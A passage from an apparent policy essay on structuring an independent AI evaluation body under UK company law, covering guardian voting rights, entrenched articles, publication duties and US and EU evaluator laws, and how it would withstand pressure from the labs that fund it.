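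| The labs and an outside guardian | The guardian and at least one lab | The labs, with the guardian's consent | Much depends on the guardian |

A lab that funds the body without becoming a member has no vote to trade. Its funding contract can still entitle it to audited accounts and a way to complain about waste, the membership benefits it can most easily justify wanting. But somebody else has to join in the labs' place. A university, a consumer group and an association of insurers would all have reasons to want accurate findings. They would also have other work, and Nominet's usual turnout suggests how quickly members lose interest.

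IPSO and the ASA avoid this problem by making the directors the only members. That denies the industry a vote, but it also means nobody outside the board can act when the board goes wrong. With seven directors, any four could remove the other three and choose their successors. Normally only the company or a member can sue a director for breach of duty, and here the directors would control the company and be its only members. The board might still come to favour the labs, because it would want the next funding round to go well. It might also bully its staff, as at OBIE, without a public authority to step in. Fixed terms and an outside appointments panel would help, although a panel that only fills vacancies can do little about a bad chair with four years left.

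A mixed membership keeps the labs as members and adds a guardian, an organisation that sells no AI, takes no money from the labs and has special rights as a member. If outsiders had only one vote each, two of them could stop the five labs from changing the articles, since five votes out of seven is only 71%. Protecting a director would take five outsiders, and all of them would have to attend, because the labs would win by five votes to four if one were absent.

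A simpler rule is to give one guardian extra votes on a few questions. On any resolution to appoint or remove a director, the guardian could have as many votes as the labs cast between them. If all five labs voted to remove the chair and the guardian voted against, the resolution would fail in a five-five tie. To pass a resolution itself, the guardian would need the support of one lab, which would make the result six to four.

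The guardian also needs oversight, because universities often take research money from AI companies, and an academy whose president admires one of the labs may not be vigilant. The articles could name a replacement in advance and end the guardian's membership if it accepts money from a lab. They should also change the rule that lets a member leave on seven days' notice, so that the guardian's resignation takes effect only once a successor has joined. Otherwise, its resignation would leave the five labs as the only members.

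### Making the rules hard to change

Section 22 of the Companies Act 2006 lets a company entrench parts of its articles, for example by requiring a 90% vote or a named person's consent to change them. The founders should do this when they register the company, while they still agree with one another, and must notify Companies House.

Entrenchment cannot prevent a change that every member agrees to, and a court with the power to alter the articles can also override it. If the five labs are the only members, an entrenched rule can stop four of them from changing it, but not all five. The findings are in most danger when all five want the same thing, such as a lower pass mark.

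For the same reason, the guardian has to be a member. If the founders kept an academy outside the company and only required its consent to changes, the five labs could unanimously agree to delete that requirement. Making the academy a member prevents this, because unanimous agreement would then have to include it.

Section 631 of the Act gives the guardian some further protection. In a company without shares, the rights of a class of members can change only in the way the articles specify or, if the articles don't specify one, with that class's consent. If the guardian is the only member of its class, the labs cannot remove its rights by vote.

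The entrenched rules should include the guardian's rights, the size of the board and its independent majority, the asset lock, the duty to publish, and the guardian's consent to new members. Without the consent requirement, a board friendly to the labs could admit their allies as members. The pass mark should not be entrenched, because a sensible threshold for this year's models may be useless next year. The entrenched rules should instead specify who sets the mark, how they consult, and their duty to publish reasons for changing it.

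Founders can also protect the findings by leaving out the provision in the model articles that lets members direct the board by special resolution. An evaluation body does not need that power.

### Can extra votes protect the chair?

Entrenchment cannot stop the members from removing a director. An article requiring a 75% vote to remove the chair would conflict with section 168, which requires only an ordinary resolution. The guardian's extra votes leave that threshold unchanged, and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted this kind of weighted voting in Bushell v Faith (1970).

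Mrs Bushell, her sister and their brother, Mr Faith, each held 100 of the 300 shares in a family company. The sisters voted to remove him as a director, but one of the company's articles gave a director's shares three votes each in any vote on removing that director, so he won by 300 votes to 200. The High Court thought this made a mockery of the law. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and the Lords upheld the article by four to one. Lord Upjohn reasoned that Parliament had made an ordinary resolution sufficient to remove a director, but had never restricted how many votes a company could attach to a share.

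In *Removal of Directors*, Ma sides with the dissenting judge, Lord Morris. The Act then in force let members remove a director "notwithstanding anything in its articles", and Ma argues that the extra votes defeated the Act's purpose because nobody could remove Mr Faith without his consent. This criticism of the result is fair, but the majority's decision is still the precedent.

The precedent applies less certainly to a guarantee company, because Lord Upjohn relied on a company's freedom to issue shares with whatever rights it likes, and a guarantee company has no shares. The Companies Act does let a guarantee company's articles depart from one vote per member, as Nominet's do, so his reasoning should still apply, though a lab could argue that it does not.

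The statute has also changed since the case. Section 168 no longer mentions the articles and overrides only an agreement between the company and the director. Cockerill and Mendelsohn (2008), in *Directors and the missing 'articles'*, described the conventional view that the articles count as such an agreement, so the change in wording has no effect. On another reading, a director who was also a member could enforce an article that protected his seat. They thought only a brave litigant would try this, and advised directors to keep negotiating for extra votes.

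They also advised that the extra votes should apply to any resolution to abolish them. Mr Faith's sisters held two-thirds of the ordinary votes, which was too few to delete his article. The five labs together would hold 83%, with the guardian holding the sixth vote. If the guardian had no other protection, the labs could delete its extra votes one day and give notice to remove the chair the next.

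The guardian's votes are easier to defend than Mr Faith's in one respect, because he used his to keep his own board seat and the guardian has no board seat to lose. The guardian can join with a single lab to remove a director who is doing the job badly.

### A duty to publish

The founders should write the publication of findings into the company's objects, the purposes that its directors must pursue.

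The duty to publish needs a deadline, because without one the board could keep putting it off. The articles might allow 30 days after the evaluators finish, and let the board withhold details only if publishing them would help an attacker, reveal a trade secret or break the law. The board would have to announce that it had withheld something and explain why.

Someone must also be able to enforce the duty to publish. The articles bind the company and its members much as a contract does, so the founders could give every member an express right to insist on publication. The evaluators are not members, so they would not have this right. Even for a member, a lawsuit would probably take longer than Lab A needs to launch its model. It would be quicker to send each finding to the guardian and the lab at the same time, and let the guardian publish it, with the same exceptions, if the board misses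 the deadline. The guardian could then be sued, and would reasonably expect the body to insure it.

### Would another legal form do better?

| Host | Could the labs own it or take its surplus? | Who replaces the board? | Who outside can step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee company with the added rules | No, while the entrenched asset lock stands | The guardian and at least one lab | A court, if the company or a member sues |
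| US non-stock nonprofit | It has no shares; the surplus depends on state law and tax status | Voting members, or the board itself if there are none | The state attorney general, mainly if it is charitable |
| Charity in the guarantee form | No | Its members | The Charity Commission, the Attorney General and the courts |
| Community interest company in the guarantee form | No, because of the statutory asset lock | Its members | The regulator and the courts |
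| Share company owned by a trust | Not while independent trustees hold all the shares | The trustees | A court, if someone entitled to sue does so |
| Statutory body | No | Usually ministers, within limits set by the Act | Parliament and the courts |

The founders of an American body such as SAFA would probably start with a non-stock nonprofit, the form FINRA uses. In Delaware, where many US companies register, such a corporation can have no voting members, and its board can then generally amend the charter alone. Founders can easily exclude the labs from voting this way, but they can just as easily create a board that is accountable to nobody. They would have to write in the outside check, as they would in Britain.

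The one technical advantage of a share company owned by a trust is that Bushell v Faith applies to it directly. But this structure keeps the labs from owning shares only as long as the trustees refuse to sell. It also raises the question of who controls the trust, because someone has to choose the trustees and remove them if they fail.

For a private body in Britain, the community interest company looks like the best starting point. It can take the guarantee form, so the founders could still have a guardian and entrenched rules. They would also get the statutory asset lock and a regulator that can, in serious cases, appoint or remove directors. Charity status offers a stronger regulator, but the labs, as members, would have uncertain legal duties, which might deter them. Neither regulator is likely to be able to judge technical standards, such as whether 20% is the right pass mark for network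 break-ins.

A statutory body could have a legal right to test a model even if its maker refused, which no private host can give itself. But ministers would gain influence over the body through appointments and the budget, and Parliament would have to find time to pass the Act.

### What only a law can add

The company's articles cannot make a lab join, and a lab that dislikes its access contract can decline to renew it. Legislators can impose duties on the labs without turning the evaluation body into a public agency, and several have begun imposing them.

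| Law | Status in December 2026 | Must a lab use an outside evaluator? | Access | Oversight of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Signed in September; in force from January 2027, with state criteria due by January 2028 | No | No compelled access | A state agency designates evaluators and can withdraw the designation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July; in force from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year | Material the auditor reasonably needs | No licensing body |
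| FRONTIER Act (US federal) | Before House committees since July | Yes, with stricter rules for the largest labs | Records, staff and systems | The Department of Commerce grants and revokes licences |
| EU AI Act | In force, with the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models available since August | No, though labs must evaluate their most powerful models | The Commission can demand access | The Commission appoints the experts it uses |

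California's law is mostly about the evaluators. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the state designate "independent verification organizations" but expressly does not require any developer to hire one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary. A lab may pay its evaluator reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Labs have a modest incentive to take part, because an audit that met the recognised standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone later sues over harm from the model.

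Illinois requires developers with more than $500m in revenue the previous year to hire an independent auditor annually or face penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York had required such a compliance audit.

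In the version that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* only requires the auditor to check whether a lab has met the law's requirements. These are mainly that the lab publish and follow a safety framework that it writes for itself. An auditor could find that Lab A had kept all its promises without testing whether the lab's model can break into a network.

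The federal bill would add a judgement on whether the promises are good enough. It has sponsors from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026) but is still pending in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

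The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place its strictest duties on developers that, over three years, took in more than $5bn and spent at least $10bn on AI development. They would have to retain a licensed evaluator to report at least every six months on whether their safety measures were adequate. The evaluator would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad one. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and officials could challenge excessive redactions.

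The EU AI Act already has enforceable rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They may do this themselves, but the European Commission can also demand access to a model, have independent experts test it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. These powers belong to the Commission, so a private evaluation body would benefit only if the Commission chose its staff as experts. The Act requires those experts to be independent of any AI provider.

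### Would the five labs' body qualify?

The three American texts define independence differently, and the choice of members matters under all of them.

The Illinois text forbids the lab and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. A company without shares has an advantage here because labs can't hold shares in it. But under unchanged model articles, each lab could take £2m if the body closed. That looks a lot like a financial interest, so the asset lock might be legally necessary. In California, the question is whether the evaluator depends on the assessed party in its operations or management, and whether that party controls its conclusions. Lab A's single vote might not rule out independence, but it would be harder to argue that the body was independent if Lab A also supplied its computers and a director.

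The federal bill is the strictest. It would require a licensed body to be independent of the AI industry as a whole, and the government could revoke the licence if a material change compromised that independence. A body whose members are five AI labs would struggle to meet this test, even with a guardian.

A law can also create a body to check the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation and whose standards would need the government's final approval. Kalkar and colleagues think no evaluator can credibly certify its own staff or methods. Under the certification scheme that 李 describes for SAFA, three labs would approve their own auditors, and *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) points out that no public supervisor would check the labs' choices.

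The FRONTIER Act would give much of this checking to the government. The Department of Commerce could order a further assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, much like the back-checks in Gujarat, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether evaluators were independent. But the developer would still choose and pay its evaluator. The bill would also protect licensed evaluators from most lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. That protection does not obviously cover a lawsuit from a lab that lost customers because of a harsh report.

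### Three attacks on the evaluation body

The improved design for the invented body combines these rules:

- The five labs and a scientific academy are the members, and the academy, as guardian, matches the labs' votes on appointing or removing directors.
- The guardian must consent to new members and to changes in the entrenched articles.
- At least five of the seven directors are independent.
- The body publishes each finding within 30 days, and the guardian receives it when the lab does.
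- Each lab signs a funding agreement with twelve months' notice and an access contract that promises 30 days with the release version of its model.

**Lab A threatens to leave.** The evaluators rate the danger from Lab A's model as "serious", and an executive tells the chair by phone that the lab is reviewing its £20m contribution. Under the model articles, Lab A can resign within a week, and the chair need not tell anyone about the call. The reserve would last six months. A chair worried about losing the money might ask the evaluators whether they could rate the danger as "moderate" instead.

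Under the improved design, Lab A owes another year's money, which extends six months of funding to eighteen. The founders should add a rule that directors and staff record any remark linking money to a finding and send the record to the guardian within two days. An executive who expects that record to become public will be more careful, though perhaps only about how they word such remarks. The duty to publish gives the chair less discretion to yield to pressure.

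The added rules would probably protect this report, but the body that wrote it may not survive, because none of them replaces the £20m. The guardian has votes but no budget, and the funding gap will be just as large when the notice year ends. Even the FRONTIER Act would only require Lab A to find another licensed evaluator, and Lab A could look for a more lenient one.

Labs A, B and C move to remove the chair because they want a replacement who will treat network break-ins less seriously. Under the model articles they win by three votes to two, and the only uncertainty is whether the chair can publish the report before the meeting.

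When all five labs vote, the guardian has five votes. If the guardian backs the chair, the motion fails by seven votes to three. If Labs D and E change sides, the vote is tied at five to five and the motion still fails. The labs cannot outnumber the independent directors by appointing new ones, because the guardian can also use its votes on appointments and the articles fix the size of the board. The labs also cannot delete these rules without the guardian.

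The labs could still try the courts or the guardian itself. They could ask a judge to rule that Bushell v Faith does not apply to a company without shares. If they won, the guardian would have only one ordinary vote. With Labs D and E it could still force a tie at three votes each, but if either of them changed sides, the chair would lose by four votes to two. The three labs could also try to influence the academy, perhaps by offering its fellows research posts. Either approach would be slower and more visible than a members' vote, which is the attack that better articles do most to stop.

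Lab A delays access to its model until three days before launch and blames a technical fault. The model articles of association contain no rules on access. The evaluators make ten break-in attempts and report that none succeeded, which Lab A's customers read as good news.

The improved design gives the body a contract to cite, so its report can state that Lab A provided three of the promised 30 days. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators conclude that they had insufficient evidence, so that a lab gains less by withholding access. That conclusion would be much less useful in Lab A's advertising than "no break-ins".

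Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator settle disputes with final, legally binding decisions. The arbitrator would need to rule quickly. If the body complained on the first day of the delay and the arbitrator ruled five days later, about 24 of the 30 days would remain. If the ruling took a month, the model would already be on sale. Lab A might also ignore the ruling, and the body would then have to go to court or expel its largest funder. The funding agreement should therefore keep Lab A liable for its notice-year funding even if it is expelled.

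Fines would add pressure, but how much depends on their size. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1m a day for each violation of its access rules, so a 27-day delay could cost a lab $27m. For a lab with revenue of $36.5bn a year, or $100m a day, that is about a quarter of one day's revenue, and it might consider the fine worth paying to avoid bad publicity at launch. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be about $1.1bn for the same lab, but it applies only to obstructing the Commission.

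The federal bill would give licensed evaluators a right of access, but a body with five labs as members would probably not get a licence. The founders could prepare for this by including an entrenched clause in the articles that ends the labs' membership on the day such a law takes effect. The guardian and other outsiders would remain as members, and the labs would be bound only by their contracts to pay and to provide access.
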